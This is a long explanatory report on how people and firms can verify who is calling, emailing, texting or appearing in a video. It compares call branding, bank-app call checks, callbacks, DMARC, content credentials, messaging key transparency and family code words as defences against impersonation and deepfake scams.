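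Names of private people are harder to verify. On many family plans, the account holder types in a name for each line and nobody checks it. Some callers, such as domestic violence shelters, also need to stay anonymous. The FCC asks for advice on both problems and on whether to check individuals' names against government identification.

NCLC (2026), an American consumer law group, and two allied organizations objected that rented numbers and false A grades make this a weak base. The objection is strongest where one company vouches for both the number and the name, since a dishonest company can falsify both. CTIA's system makes this harder by using a separate vetting agent. As of early December 2026, no final rule seems to have followed.

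### Checking with the bank's app

In September 2023, the British app-based bank Monzo added a screen to its app that shows whether a Monzo employee is on the phone with the customer at that moment. If the screen shows no call, the customer should hang up and tap the screen to report the impersonation attempt. Monzo also promises never to call without arranging it first in the app's chat.

The screen works regardless of what number the caller displays or how convincing the voice is. Monzo also tells customers to hang up on anyone who claims the status screen is broken, which removes the scammer's easiest excuse. If the phone has no internet connection, the app warns that it cannot check the call. Monzo then advises customers not to talk to anyone claiming to be from the bank until the connection returns, according to the Android Developers Blog (2024).

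One possible weakness is a relay attack. A fraudster could keep the customer on one line and call Monzo on another, posing as the customer and relaying the bank's security questions and the customer's answers. If the screen also counts calls that customers make to the bank, it would show a live call and reassure the customer. A call they had not arranged should still make them suspicious.

British losses to impersonation scams were about £170 million in the year before the launch, according to Monzo's *Making it clear when we're on a call with you* (2023). Which?'s *Monzo unveils three fraud-fighting tools* reports that customers used the screen to report more than 4,000 fraud attempts in part of one year. This shows that people use the screen, but not how much money it saved, because some of those customers would have hung up anyway and the count omits victims who never looked.

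Google has automated the check so that customers do not have to remember to do it. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, an Android phone checks with the bank's app whether the call is genuine and hangs up if the bank cannot confirm it (Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*). Google announced the feature in May 2026, and Reverseau's *Android 17 Adds Auto-Hangup for Bank Impersonation Scam Calls* lists Revolut, Itaú and Nubank as the first banks to take part.

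Google presents this as a defense against spoofed bank numbers. A scammer who calls from an ordinary mobile number and claims to be from the bank would presumably get through, since nothing about the number would prompt the phone to check with any particular app. The two designs work well together because Monzo's screen would expose that caller, though only if the customer opens it.

### Calling back

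The builder can also hang up and call Halden on a number from an old invoice. Spoofing changes only the number that a call displays, so the network still sends the builder's call to Halden's office, even if the first caller was a fraudster showing the same number.

A callback number has to come from a source the caller could not have influenced, such as a bank card, a signed contract or a contact saved long ago. A number that the caller reads out or that arrives by text during the call can lead back to the fraudster. So can a search result, because scammers publish fake helplines. On some landlines, the first call can stay connected briefly after the person called hangs up, so it is safer to call back from another phone.

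Calling back fails if a criminal controls the real line, for instance by persuading the mobile company to move the number to a new SIM card or by setting up call forwarding. This is hard to notice because the person who answers will sound ready for the call. Calling back can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a long queue or a switchboard that cannot find the employee who called. T-Mobile sells businesses a service that shows one number, controlled by the firm, on employees' outgoing calls so that return calls reach the firm.

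Callbacks also work when a firm doubts that a caller is its customer. A bank, for example, can hang up and call the number it has on file, as long as nobody has recently changed that number.

### Proof inside the call

Researchers have tried to send the cryptographic check through the call's audio, so that it needs neither a data connection nor help from phone companies. AuthLoop, published by American university researchers in 2016, used tones like those of an old modem to carry an exchange modeled on the one that secures websites. The tones travel over almost any phone line, but people cannot talk normally while the tones are playing.

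The same research group followed in 2017 with AuthentiCall, which moved the exchange to a data connection. The phones also compared short fingerprints of the speech during the call to reveal tampering. Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *BVI*, object that AuthentiCall relies on a central service for trust, and that this service also keeps the results.

Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, returned to the sound channel but hid the exchange under normal conversation. If Halden and the builder used their system, CallShield, the two phones would first need a shared secret key, which the parties would set up in advance, perhaps at a meeting. When the bookkeeper calls, the phones then exchange four messages:

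1. Halden's phone sends a fixed 8-bit pattern to announce that it wants to prove itself.
2. The builder's phone replies with a fresh 64-bit random challenge, which guards against replays, and a 64-bit session number.
3. Halden's phone combines those 128 bits with the shared key to compute a message authentication code, and sends the first 128 bits of it. Only someone with the same key can produce or check such a code.
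4. The builder's phone computes the code too. If the two match, it sends a closing pattern.

The messages travel as an audio watermark, a faint change to the speech that listeners barely notice. A neural network on one phone hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of sound, and a network on the other phone reads it. At the standard watermark strength, the receiving phone read 92% of the bits correctly on clean recordings. That is too few for cryptography, where one wrong bit makes the answer invalid. CallShield therefore expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits with an error-correcting code that can repair up to 55 mistakes, more than the roughly 41 expected when 8% of the bits are wrong.

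This redundancy makes the system slow. The channel carries 25 bits a second, so the challenge and the answer, both long messages, each take about 21 seconds to send, including a 15-bit start marker. The whole exchange takes 54.8 seconds without retries and averages about 62 seconds with them. The slowest run took 106 seconds.

Rabhi and colleagues trained and tested the system on Switchboard, a collection of about 260 hours of real American phone conversations. They played the recordings through a simulated phone line with random delays of up to 120 milliseconds, plus noise, echo or filtering. The table shows how often all four messages got through.

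| Condition | First attempt | Up to two retries, same watermark strength | Up to two retries, stronger watermark each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 86.4% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| High frequencies cut from 20% of the message | 70.0% | 85.6% | 98.2% |
| Only a middle band kept in 20% of the message | 62.2% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

The system never accepted an attacker who lacked the key. That follows from the mathematics, since guessing a 128-bit code is hopeless.

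The success rates would probably be lower on real calls. The tests used no live network, and the listed distortions do not include mobile networks' speech compression, which discards the kind of faint detail a watermark depends on. Errors also seem to come in clusters. If bit errors were independent, a 16-bit message would arrive intact about 26% of the time at 92% accuracy, but the measured rate was 67%. The researchers acknowledge that their error model ignores such clusters.

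Many of the failures happened during silence or low, drawn-out vowels. This is a practical problem because the builder's phone has to hide its 21-second challenge in the builder's own speech, and someone hearing bad news says little.

A caller without CallShield sends no opening pattern, so the builder's phone can mark the call as unauthenticated fairly soon. But the pattern is public, so an impersonator could send it and then fail the challenge, gaining a minute or more to frighten the builder. The check also happens only once, so it does not protect the rest of the conversation, and the design relies on nobody being able to take over a call in progress.

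Shared keys suit a family or two small firms better than a bank. A bank would have to store one for every customer, and a thief who copied them could pose as the bank to its customers and as the customers to the bank. BVI avoids this with public keys. A company lists its public key and approved phone numbers on a public blockchain, and its caller signs a random number sent by the customer's phone. The customer needs the software but no earlier contact with the company. So far Pothapala and colleagues have tested only a prototype, in 27 automated scenarios and in simulations, not a working phone service.

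### Choosing between them

| Method | Who has to set it up | If the other side lacks it | Protection for the firm against a fake customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call branding | The calling firm; the called person's phone company and handset must support it | The screen shows only a number or a database name | None |
| Confirmation in an app | The firm, and a customer with its app | The customer has to call back | None from the status screen alone |
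| Calling back | Nobody, but the person needs a number from a safe source | Works with any phone that takes calls | Good, if the number on file is current and nobody has hijacked it |
| CallShield | Both sides, with a shared key | The phone marks the call as unauthenticated | Good, if the customer makes the call and has a key |
| BVI | The firm registers a key; the called person needs the software | The phone shows no verified mark | None |

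For banks and other firms whose customers already use an app, confirmation in the app is the best option now. The customer proved who they were when they opened the account, and the app can show directly whether the firm is calling. Call branding is more useful when the two sides have no such link, for example when a hospital calls a new patient. Halden and the builder have no app in common, but they can use a callback, which takes only a few minutes and is the only one of these methods that works on a landline today.

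## Proving who sent a message or published a recording

A callback can settle doubts about a phone call, but a fraudster who wants the builder to pay into a new account will often write instead. Email originally had the same weakness as the old phone network, because the sending computer supplied the From address and nothing in the design checked it.

### One email, three checks

Suppose Halden Timber emails invoice 118 to the builder from accounts@haldentimber.example. The message has two sender addresses. The builder sees the From address, but most mail programs hide the return address, which mail servers use to report failed deliveries. The two can differ for good reasons, for example when a mailing company sends newsletters for a firm.

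The builder's mail provider runs three checks using the domain name system (DNS), a public directory where the owner of an internet domain publishes technical records.

**SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) verifies the server that delivered the message. Halden publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The provider looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the delivering server is on it.

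**DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature. Halden's mail server signs the From line and a fingerprint of the text with a private key and adds a header naming the signing domain. The provider fetches the public key from that domain's DNS records and checks the signature. Halden does not need a certificate, because only someone who controls the domain can publish a key there.

Neither SPF nor DKIM verifies the address that the builder sees. Someone who owns fraudster.example can type Halden's address into the From line, use fraudster.example in the return address and sign the message with that domain's key. Both checks will correctly pass for fraudster.example.

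**DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes that gap. The provider requires at least one of the two passes to belong to the domain in the From line. The standard calls this match alignment. Relaxed alignment, the default, also accepts a related subdomain such as mail.haldentimber.example, while strict alignment requires the domains to be identical.

| Message showing Halden's address | SPF passes for | DKIM signature valid for | DMARC |
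|---|---|---|---|
| Sent from Halden's own mail server | haldentimber.example | haldentimber.example | Pass |
| Forwarded to the builder by a trade association | Nobody, or the association | haldentimber.example | Pass |
| Sent by Halden's new invoicing service, not yet set up | invoicer.example | invoicer.example | Fail |
| Sent by the fraudster | fraudster.example | fraudster.example | Fail |

Halden's invoicing service and the fraudster both fail the check. If a firm asks providers to refuse every message that fails, starting on the first day, it will lose some of its own invoices.

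Relaxed alignment also has a weakness. If Halden once let a contractor run shop.haldentimber.example and forgot about it, whoever now controls that subdomain can send mail that passes as Halden's.

### From monitoring to rejection

Halden's DMARC record tells providers how Halden wants them to treat mail that fails. With p=none, they deliver it as they otherwise would. With p=quarantine, they treat it as suspicious, which usually means sending it to the spam folder, and with p=reject they refuse it. If the record also gives an address for reports, participating providers send Halden a summary, normally every day, of the servers that sent mail under its name and whether that mail passed. Halden would find the invoicing service in these reports, set it up to sign with a Halden key, and do the same for any other legitimate senders until only unauthorized mail fails.

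*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current standard, which replaced a 2015 version in May. Herr and Levine warn that a domain owner may need many months of reports to be sure that all its own mail passes. They advise against p=reject for any domain whose users might post to mailing lists. They say an owner who wants p=reject anyway should first spend at least a month on p=none and an equally long period on p=quarantine.

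A mailing list resends each message from its own server, so SPF no longer aligns. Many lists also add a footer, which breaks the DKIM signature. A subscriber's provider may then refuse a genuine message, and the list software may treat the subscriber's address as dead and remove it. Lists have worked around this by putting their own address in the From line.

The standard therefore forbids providers from rejecting a message solely because the domain's policy is p=reject. Without other evidence, they should treat the message as if the policy were p=quarantine. Herr and Levine concede that few providers take such precautions and that their advice is unlikely to change this. For Halden, p=reject is a strong request that each provider interprets in its own way.

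### How many domains enforce

A domain enforces DMARC if its policy is quarantine or reject. The share of enforcing domains depends heavily on which domains a survey includes. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* covers highly ranked web domains scanned on August 14, 2026. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) uses a list of the top million. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 1.8 million domains, and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million.

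| Source | Domains counted | Publish a DMARC record | Enforce it | Enforcers among publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | 99,300 | 58.1% | about 37% | 64.0% |
| Berezin | about 1 million | about 46% | about 22% | 46.9% |
| EasyDMARC | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | about 44% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42.0% |

Palisade (2026), the company Chenard runs, found that among the top 1,000 domains, 83.4% of those that publish a DMARC record enforce it. DMARCguard cites a December 2025 crawl of 73.3 million domains by Red Sift, another email security company, in which only 2.5% had p=reject. Most of these companies sell DMARC services and so benefit from alarming figures, but their figures consistently show that small domains, such as a timber yard's, are much less likely to be protected than large ones, such as a bank's.

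Many domain owners publish a record and then forget it. The most common record in Berezin's data, on 58,064 domains, is a bare p=none with no address for reports. It doesn't protect anyone, and without reports the owner lacks the information needed to move to a stricter policy.

Some of those records probably exist because Gmail and Yahoo, in February 2024, began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail and publish a DMARC record, though a policy of p=none was enough. Gmail slows down mail that breaks the rules and returns an error code naming the problem, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier requirement that mail to Gmail carry some form of authentication had already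 cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

These are large effects on authentication, but the figures do not measure fraud. The count of unauthenticated mail falls by the same amount whether a newsletter company starts signing its messages or a spammer stops sending the same number. Berezin also found that the rules raised the number of DMARC records without a matching rise in enforcement. The share of DMARC publishers enforcing their policies fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July 2026 snapshot. Americans' reported losses to business email compromise rose from $2.8 billion in 2024 to just over $3 billion in 2025.

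A domain that enforces DMARC can publish a logo for mail programs to show beside its messages, under a scheme called BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification). Gmail requires a certificate for the logo and adds a blue check mark if the certificate is based on a registered trademark. The check mark matters more than the logo, because anyone with a free Google account can upload Halden's logo as a profile photo, and Gmail shows it in the same spot.

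### Mail that passes every check

DMARC protects only the exact domain in the From line. Fraudsters have three easy ways around it.

A fraudster can register a lookalike domain. In many typefaces, haldentirnber.example, with "rn" in place of the "m", is hard to tell from haldentimber.example. As the domain's owner, the fraudster can publish an SPF list, a DKIM key and even p=reject, and every message will pass DMARC. Security company Darktrace found that 70% of the 32 million phishing emails it detected in 2025 passed DMARC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. Only 1.6 million of them came from newly created domains, so blocking new domains would miss most of them.

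That 70% is far above the 10.4% that *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) reports for January 2020, when fewer than half of clean emails passed. The two figures come from different customers and filters, so they don't establish a trend, but fraudsters plausibly adopted authentication along with everyone else. About 89% of all the mail processed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, passed in early 2026. A pass is therefore only weak evidence that a message is honest. It is mainly useful because it lets a provider judge mail from a known domain by that domain's past behavior.

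An even simpler method is to use a free webmail account. The From line can include a display name beside the address, and many phones show only the name. A message from "Halden Timber Accounts" at a free provider passes DMARC because the provider really did send it, so DMARC enforcement by Halden would not stop it. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026), from the industry group APWG, includes an analysis by the security company Fortra of thousands of attempted business email compromises. Of these, 69% came from free webmail accounts, down from 74% in the previous quarter.

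Some filters look for the names of a company's executives in outside senders' display names. Scammers have responded by swapping the text of the display name and the subject line, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). The most prolific gang in Fortra's data, Scripted Sparrow, sends accounts departments bogus invoices for executive coaching. Below the invoice, the gang types a fake earlier exchange in which one of the company's executives approves the expense. None of the three checks verifies who wrote quoted text. The average wire transfer that fraudsters requested in the second quarter of 2026 was $61,732.

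The third way is to hijack a real mailbox. If a criminal has the bookkeeper's password, the message comes from Halden's server with Halden's signature, and it may continue a genuine conversation about invoice 118. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that attackers got in by phishing in 40% of the incidents it handled in 2025, and that they increasingly used the first compromised account to target colleagues and business partners. The builder has no technical sign to look for in such a message, so the only clue is the request to use a new account number.

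### Signing for a person

DKIM proves that Halden's domain sent a message, but not which employee wrote it. S/MIME (Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions) lets the bookkeeper sign with a personal key. A certificate authority ties the key to the bookkeeper's email address, and stricter certificates also tie it to a name and employer that the authority has checked. The builder's mail program verifies the signature and marks the message as signed.

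Signing messages helps against a hijacked mailbox if the key is somewhere the thief can't reach, such as a smart card or the bookkeeper's own computer. The thief can then read and send mail but can't sign it. However, the simplest kind of certificate requires only proof of control over the mailbox, so a thief already inside could apply for a new one. The builder would also have to notice that the signature mark was missing, which is hard unless every earlier message from Halden had one.

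Few firms outside government use S/MIME. Herr and Levine leave it out of their standard, partly because of the work of issuing certificates and distributing keys, which they call a showstopper in many instances. That work might be worthwhile for two companies that exchange large payments every week, but it probably isn't for a builder with forty suppliers.

### Names on text messages

A business can send a text message that shows a name, such as "MyBank", instead of a number. Where no registry of sender names exists, the sender can often use any name. Phones group messages by sender name, so a forged text appears in the same thread as the bank's real ones. Fraudsters used this trick against customers of OCBC, a Singaporean bank, in December 2021.

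A sender-name registry reserves each name for one organization. Singapore's began operating in March 2022 after a pilot, according to Commsrisk, a news site about fraud and risk in telecoms. Organizations have to identify themselves to SGNIC, the company that runs the registry, and each name goes to whoever applies first. Registration became mandatory on January 31, 2023, when the registry had issued more than 2,600 names to 1,200 organizations. Phone companies at first delivered texts with unregistered names under the label "Likely-SCAM", and the regulator planned to have them blocked after July 2023.

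Scams by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, but much of the drop may not be due to the registry. The starting quarter included the OCBC attack, registration was still voluntary, and banks stopped putting links in their texts in early 2022. IMDA, the regulator, also lists network-wide scanning of texts among the measures that began that year. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

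The total number of scams did not fall with them. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports the first annual drop on record in 2025, so cases did not decline in 2023 or 2024, when the registry was already mandatory. By 2025, 84.1% of scams began on online platforms, and social media and messaging apps were the most common ways to reach victims. This fits with fraudsters having moved to channels the registry doesn't cover, though people were also spending more time on those channels.

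Fraudsters still use texts. Singapore blocked 11 million potential scam texts in the first half of 2026, according to MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry. The registry covers only sender names, so it doesn't stop scams sent from ordinary mobile numbers. It also can't stop an SMS blaster, a portable fake phone mast that sends texts directly to nearby phones, bypassing phone companies.

Verified business messaging goes further than a registry. On RCS, a successor to SMS, a business sends messages through an approved account, and recipients see its verified name and logo with a verification mark. WhatsApp offers businesses a similar badge. A fraudster cannot simply type in a bank's name as the sender, and the bank can move its customers to a channel where a forgery would look different. The difference may be slight, though, because an ordinary account can copy the logo and lack only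 the badge. A bank that sends plain texts to phones that don't support RCS also gets customers used to messages without the mark.

### Signed photos and videos

Authenticating a call or an email means checking who is making contact, but a recording may reach the viewer through dozens of strangers, so the viewer needs to know where it came from. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and editing history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

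Suppose a broadcaster films an interview with a well-known investor. The signing would go roughly like this:

1. The camera creates a record, called a manifest, that can include the device, the time and the way the file came about.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the video and puts that in the manifest too.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
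4. When the broadcaster trims the video, the editing software writes a new manifest that lists the edits, refers back to the camera's manifest and carries a fresh signature.
5. The viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signatures and looks for the certificates' issuers on a list of trusted ones.

If someone replaces the investor's face or voice, the fingerprint no longer matches. OpenAI and Google use the same method to identify AI-generated images, attaching a manifest that labels them as made by AI.

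A valid credential, like any other signature, doesn't show that the content is true. For example, a camera that films a fake video playing on a screen will sign an accurate record of that filming.

This data is closer to tamper-evident than to "tamperproof", the word used in a Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reposted. Altering the manifest breaks its signature, but anyone can delete it without changing how the picture looks. Social media sites often delete it unintentionally when they compress uploads. Even if the manifest survived, it would no longer match the compressed file, so the site would have to check the original on arrival and sign a new version. A screenshot doesn't carry over any of the data. An invisible watermark can point back to a stored copy of the manifest, but the watermark has to survive the same compression. The World Privacy Forum, a research group,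 discusses both the removal of this data and the caveats to using watermarks to recover it.

The publication Indicator posted synthetic images and videos to test how well platforms label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67% of the posts. YouTube labeled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Whether a post was labeled depended on the tool that made the file, the device that uploaded it and the platform.

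Platforms miss some AI labels partly because AI companies mark their files differently. OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA standard, and Meta's AI tool puts an unsigned tag in the file instead, according to IPTC. Pinterest recognized OpenAI's signed data but not Google's. LinkedIn recognized both but missed Meta's tag. IPTC's managing director argued that the platforms have the skill to fix this and need to make it a priority.

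A missing credential is almost no evidence that a recording is fake. Most genuine recordings never had one because the camera or phone didn't support it, and many of the rest lost theirs before reaching the viewer. A fraudster can use a tool that doesn't sign recordings, or strip the credential in seconds. The system is opt-in (C2PA, 2025), so it helps honest publishers prove a claim but doesn't expose dishonest ones.

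Content Credentials work best when the recipient can ask for the original file. A news editor can require it from a freelance photographer, and an insurer can require it from a customer claiming for a damaged roof. Neither has to rely on a social media site to preserve the file's history, and both can reject a file that arrives without it. In guidance from January 2025, the U.S. Department of Defense also said the technology has uses beyond photojournalism and urged organizations to start preparing for common ones.

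### Faked public figures in advertisements

Investment fraud, which makes up most of the AI-linked losses reported to the FBI, is a much harder case. Typically, a video seems to show a famous investor or politician recommending a trading platform. The viewer has never met this person, so they have no saved number to call back, no earlier correspondence to compare and no app that could confirm the message. They also can't ask for the original file.

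It would barely help if the real investor signed every video, because viewers would have to know this and remember it while watching one that promises a fortune. The fraudster could even publish a video with a valid credential under the name of an obscure media company, since the signer doesn't have to be the person on the screen.

Platforms have a chance to check who is behind a paid ad, because a customer pays for it. APWG's report for the second quarter of 2026 cites a finding by the security company ZeroFox that malicious activity in ads on Meta's platforms rose 571% from the first quarter. The size of the problem is hard to judge from this figure, because the starting count wasn't published and ZeroFox sells protection against such threats.

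Under advertiser verification, the platform checks the identity documents or company papers of whoever buys an ad, and may show viewers the verified name. This makes it harder for someone whose account the platform has closed to return under another name. It helps viewers less, because "Paid for by Brightwell Media Ltd" can be accurate under a fake video of a finance minister, and few people would look up the company. Criminals can also hijack or rent verified accounts, just as they can use SIM boxes to borrow real phone numbers.

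Checking whether an advertiser is allowed to sell investments suits this fraud better than checking only its identity. Since 2021, Google has required financial advertisers in Britain to show that the financial regulator has authorized them or that they are exempt. A fake trading platform can produce company papers fairly easily, but it can't easily show authorization without impersonating an authorized firm, and Google can contact that firm to check. Viewers don't have to judge the face, the voice or the small print themselves.

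Such a rule applies only to ads that the platform recognizes as financial. A fraudster can use the same faked video to advertise a free course or a news story, then bring up money later in a private chat. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary, unpaid posts. In 2024, Meta began testing another approach, using software that compares faces in suspicious ads with the profile photos of public figures. This is a narrower form of detection than spotting synthetic media, because the software only checks whether an ad that already looks like a scam shows a famous face.

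## Proving that a friend, relative or colleague is really there

Unlike the viewers of a fake advertisement, a mother and her daughter have probably messaged each other from the same two phones for years. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal can use part of that history as proof that the same phone is still at the other end. They use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices at the two ends hold the keys needed to read the messages.

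When the daughter installs such an app, her phone creates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the company's server, which works as a directory. The first time the mother writes to her, the mother's app looks up the key listed under the daughter's phone number and saves it. From then on, nobody without the matching private key can write as the daughter in that conversation unless the key changes, and the app can show a notice when it does. Copying the daughter's voice, writing style or caller ID doesn't give an impersonator the key.

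The app therefore proves that the key is the same as last time, but not whose key it was at first contact. The company ties an account to a phone number by texting it a code, so the mother learns only that the account's owner could read texts sent to that number. A scammer who writes "I broke my phone, this is my new number" has a real account with a real key. The main warning sign is that the message opens a new conversation instead of continuing the old one.

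The key also doesn't show who is holding the phone. A thief with the daughter's unlocked phone can write as her. A criminal who tricks her into linking another device to her Signal account can do the same, and her contacts see no change of key. If the criminal instead takes over her number and registers it again, her contacts can see that the key changed, but it also changes whenever somebody buys a new phone or reinstalls the app.

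### Comparing keys by hand

Relying on the directory also allows a key-swap attack. Someone who controls the server could give the mother their own key in place of the daughter's, read each message, encrypt it again with the daughter's real key and pass it on. Yen (2026) calls this attack very advanced and unlikely in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Signal's account of its newest defense. But it has probably happened on a smaller app, IronChat. Dutch police decrypted 258,000 IronChat messages in 2018, and a Dutch news network concluded that the police had most likely changed users' keys.

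The mother and daughter can rule out a swap by comparing keys outside the app. Signal shows each of them a 60-digit safety number and a QR code that the other's phone can scan. The numbers match if neither key has been swapped.

Few people compare encryption keys unprompted. In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of friends to send a credit card number through WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger, after first making sure that they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages. Twelve pairs who got only a general warning completed the key comparison in 14% of attempts. Another 24 pairs, who read slides telling them to check that both saw the same key, succeeded in 79%. These pairs took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the comparison screen and another 7.8 minutes to finish.

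Even 79% overstates the success rate, because the researchers counted any comparison of keys as a success. Many pairs sent the key as a text in the same conversation, where an attacker in the middle could replace it. On WhatsApp, at most 13 of the 24 pairs used a method the researchers considered secure, such as scanning the code in person, and on Messenger at most eight did. On Viber, 23 pairs did, because the app showed the key only during an in-app call.

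A realistic threat doesn't guarantee that people will detect an interception. In *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?*, Häring, Grohs and colleagues (2024) had 18 people play whistleblowers in an authoritarian state who needed to reach journalists over a modified version of Signal. A red banner led them to the key check, and the researchers simulated an interception. Six participants failed to detect it, and a seventh behaved insecurely because of a new method the researchers were testing.

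That method, SOAP, uses an account that the other person is known to own. The mother's app asks the daughter to prove that she controls, say, her Microsoft account. The daughter logs in, and Microsoft signs a statement that ties the account to a scrambled form of the chat's safety number. The mother's app checks the signature and the number, and the mother decides whether the account name is her daughter's. An impersonator could still fool her by hijacking the account, or by opening one with a similar name that she accepts.

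Most of the untrained pairs in the 2017 study relied instead on the other person's voice, their face on video or a question about shared memories. These checks were reasonable at the time, but AI has weakened all of them. It has also weakened key comparison at a distance, since reading out 60 digits over the phone helps only if the listener can trust the voice reading them. Scanning the code in person avoids this problem.

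### Letting the app check the keys

Key transparency automates much of the comparison. The messaging company keeps a log of which key belongs to which phone number, and the apps check that everyone sees the same log. The idea goes back at least to CONIKS, a 2015 research design. *DKVE*, a 2026 proposal, cites CONIKS and several successors.

The log is a hash tree. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and the tree combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. Suppose a log has four entries with the fingerprints 12, 45, 7 and 30, and the third entry ties the daughter's number to her key. In this toy version, the software combines two neighboring fingerprints by adding 10 times the left one to 3 times the right one and keeping the remainder after division by 97.

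- 12 and 45 give 255, which leaves 61.
- 7 and 30 give 160, which leaves 63.
- 61 and 63 give 799, which leaves 23.

The company publishes the last number, 23, which is called the tree head. To prove that the daughter's entry is in the log, the server sends the mother's app two numbers, 30 and 61. The app combines 7 with 30 to get 63, then 61 with 63 to get 23, which matches the tree head. If somebody had swapped in a false entry with the fingerprint 8, the app would get 53 and the check would fail.

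A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the company adds two entries with fingerprints 50 and 21, which combine to 78. Combining the old tree head, 23, with 78 gives the new one, 76. An app that remembers 23 needs only 78 to confirm that the new log contains the old one unchanged.

With numbers this small, a cheat could easily find a false entry that gives the right answer. Real fingerprints are long enough to make that hopeless. A proof for a log of a billion entries needs only about 30 fingerprints. Signal adds a second kind of tree, sorted by user, so that an app can find a user's latest entry without reading the whole log.

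These proofs work only if the mother and daughter see the same tree head. Auditors are meant to ensure this. They check that each update to Signal's log adds one entry and changes nothing else, then sign the new head. They never sign two versions of the same head. Signal's apps require recent signatures from three auditors, according to Trail of Bits (2026), a security company that runs one of them without pay. Cloudflare runs another, and Signal runs the third. The signatures may be up to seven days old, so someone who controlled the server could show people different logs for at most a week before the apps began to display warnings.

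Auditors can't tell whether a new entry is true. If someone at the company properly logs a false key under the daughter's number, the tree is still consistent. The daughter's own app has to catch this by regularly looking up her entry and comparing it with the keys on her devices. Yen explains that her contacts also need to repeat their checks, because an attacker could log a false key and later restore the real one. Key transparency therefore detects a swap afterward but doesn't prevent it.

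| Messenger | Running since | Outside auditors | What the user should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2023 | Cloudflare | If the automatic check fails, Meta (2023) recommends comparing keys by hand |
| Facebook Messenger | November 2025 | Cloudflare | Covers one-on-one chats |
| Signal | August 2026 | Cloudflare and Trail of Bits | Checking a contact takes a tap and requires the contact's phone number |

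Apple added a similar check to iMessage in December 2023, but users have to turn it on. Messenger adds hundreds of thousands of keys about every two minutes, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), partly because it lists a separate key for every device.

If Signal finds an unexpected key under a user's number, the app reports that automatic verification is "currently unavailable for your device". Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* also lists harmless reasons the feature can be unavailable, such as a wrong clock setting, so a user under attack would probably mistake the message for a glitch.

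The same help page says the check does not verify anyone's real-world identity or prevent impersonation. If the mother saves the "new number" scammer as a contact, the scammer's account can get a green check mark and the words "Encryption verified". Key transparency protects against whoever controls the server. A scammer with a cloned voice doesn't need to attack the server, so most families gain less from key transparency than journalists and dissidents do.

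### The family code word

A code word needs no app and works over any phone. The daughter and mother agree on a word or phrase, and the mother asks for it when a caller claims to be the daughter and says she is in trouble. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, recommends something memorable but unusual that nobody could find in the family's social media posts, which rules out pets' names and favorite teams. Two unrelated words, such as "copper giraffe", would do. The family should agree on them in person, not in a message that somebody might later read.

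The code word is a shared secret, like the key in CallShield, the research system that hides a cryptographic check in the sound of a call. But CallShield never sends its key, while the daughter has to say the word aloud, so anyone who hears it can repeat it. A scammer could call the daughter first with a clone of her mother's voice, say "somebody is pretending to be you, what's our word?", and then call the mother with the answer. It helps if the person who answers a call asks for the word and never says it, and if the family picks a new one as soon as anyone has said it to a caller who might have been a stranger.

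Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes an alternative that a scammer can't reuse. Both people load the same secret into an authenticator app, which uses it and the current time to compute a new code, usually six digits every 30 seconds. One person reads out the first half of the code and the other answers with the second. A scammer who hears three digits has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the other three. But a scammer who has both people on the line can relay each half to the other person. A frightened parent would also have to find and open an app during the call.

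Some families set up code words. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in one American housing complex, and many of them already had a code word. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, said her family had adopted code words after scammers made fake emergency calls to older people she knew. Studies like these can't show how common code words are, and no survey seems to have measured it.

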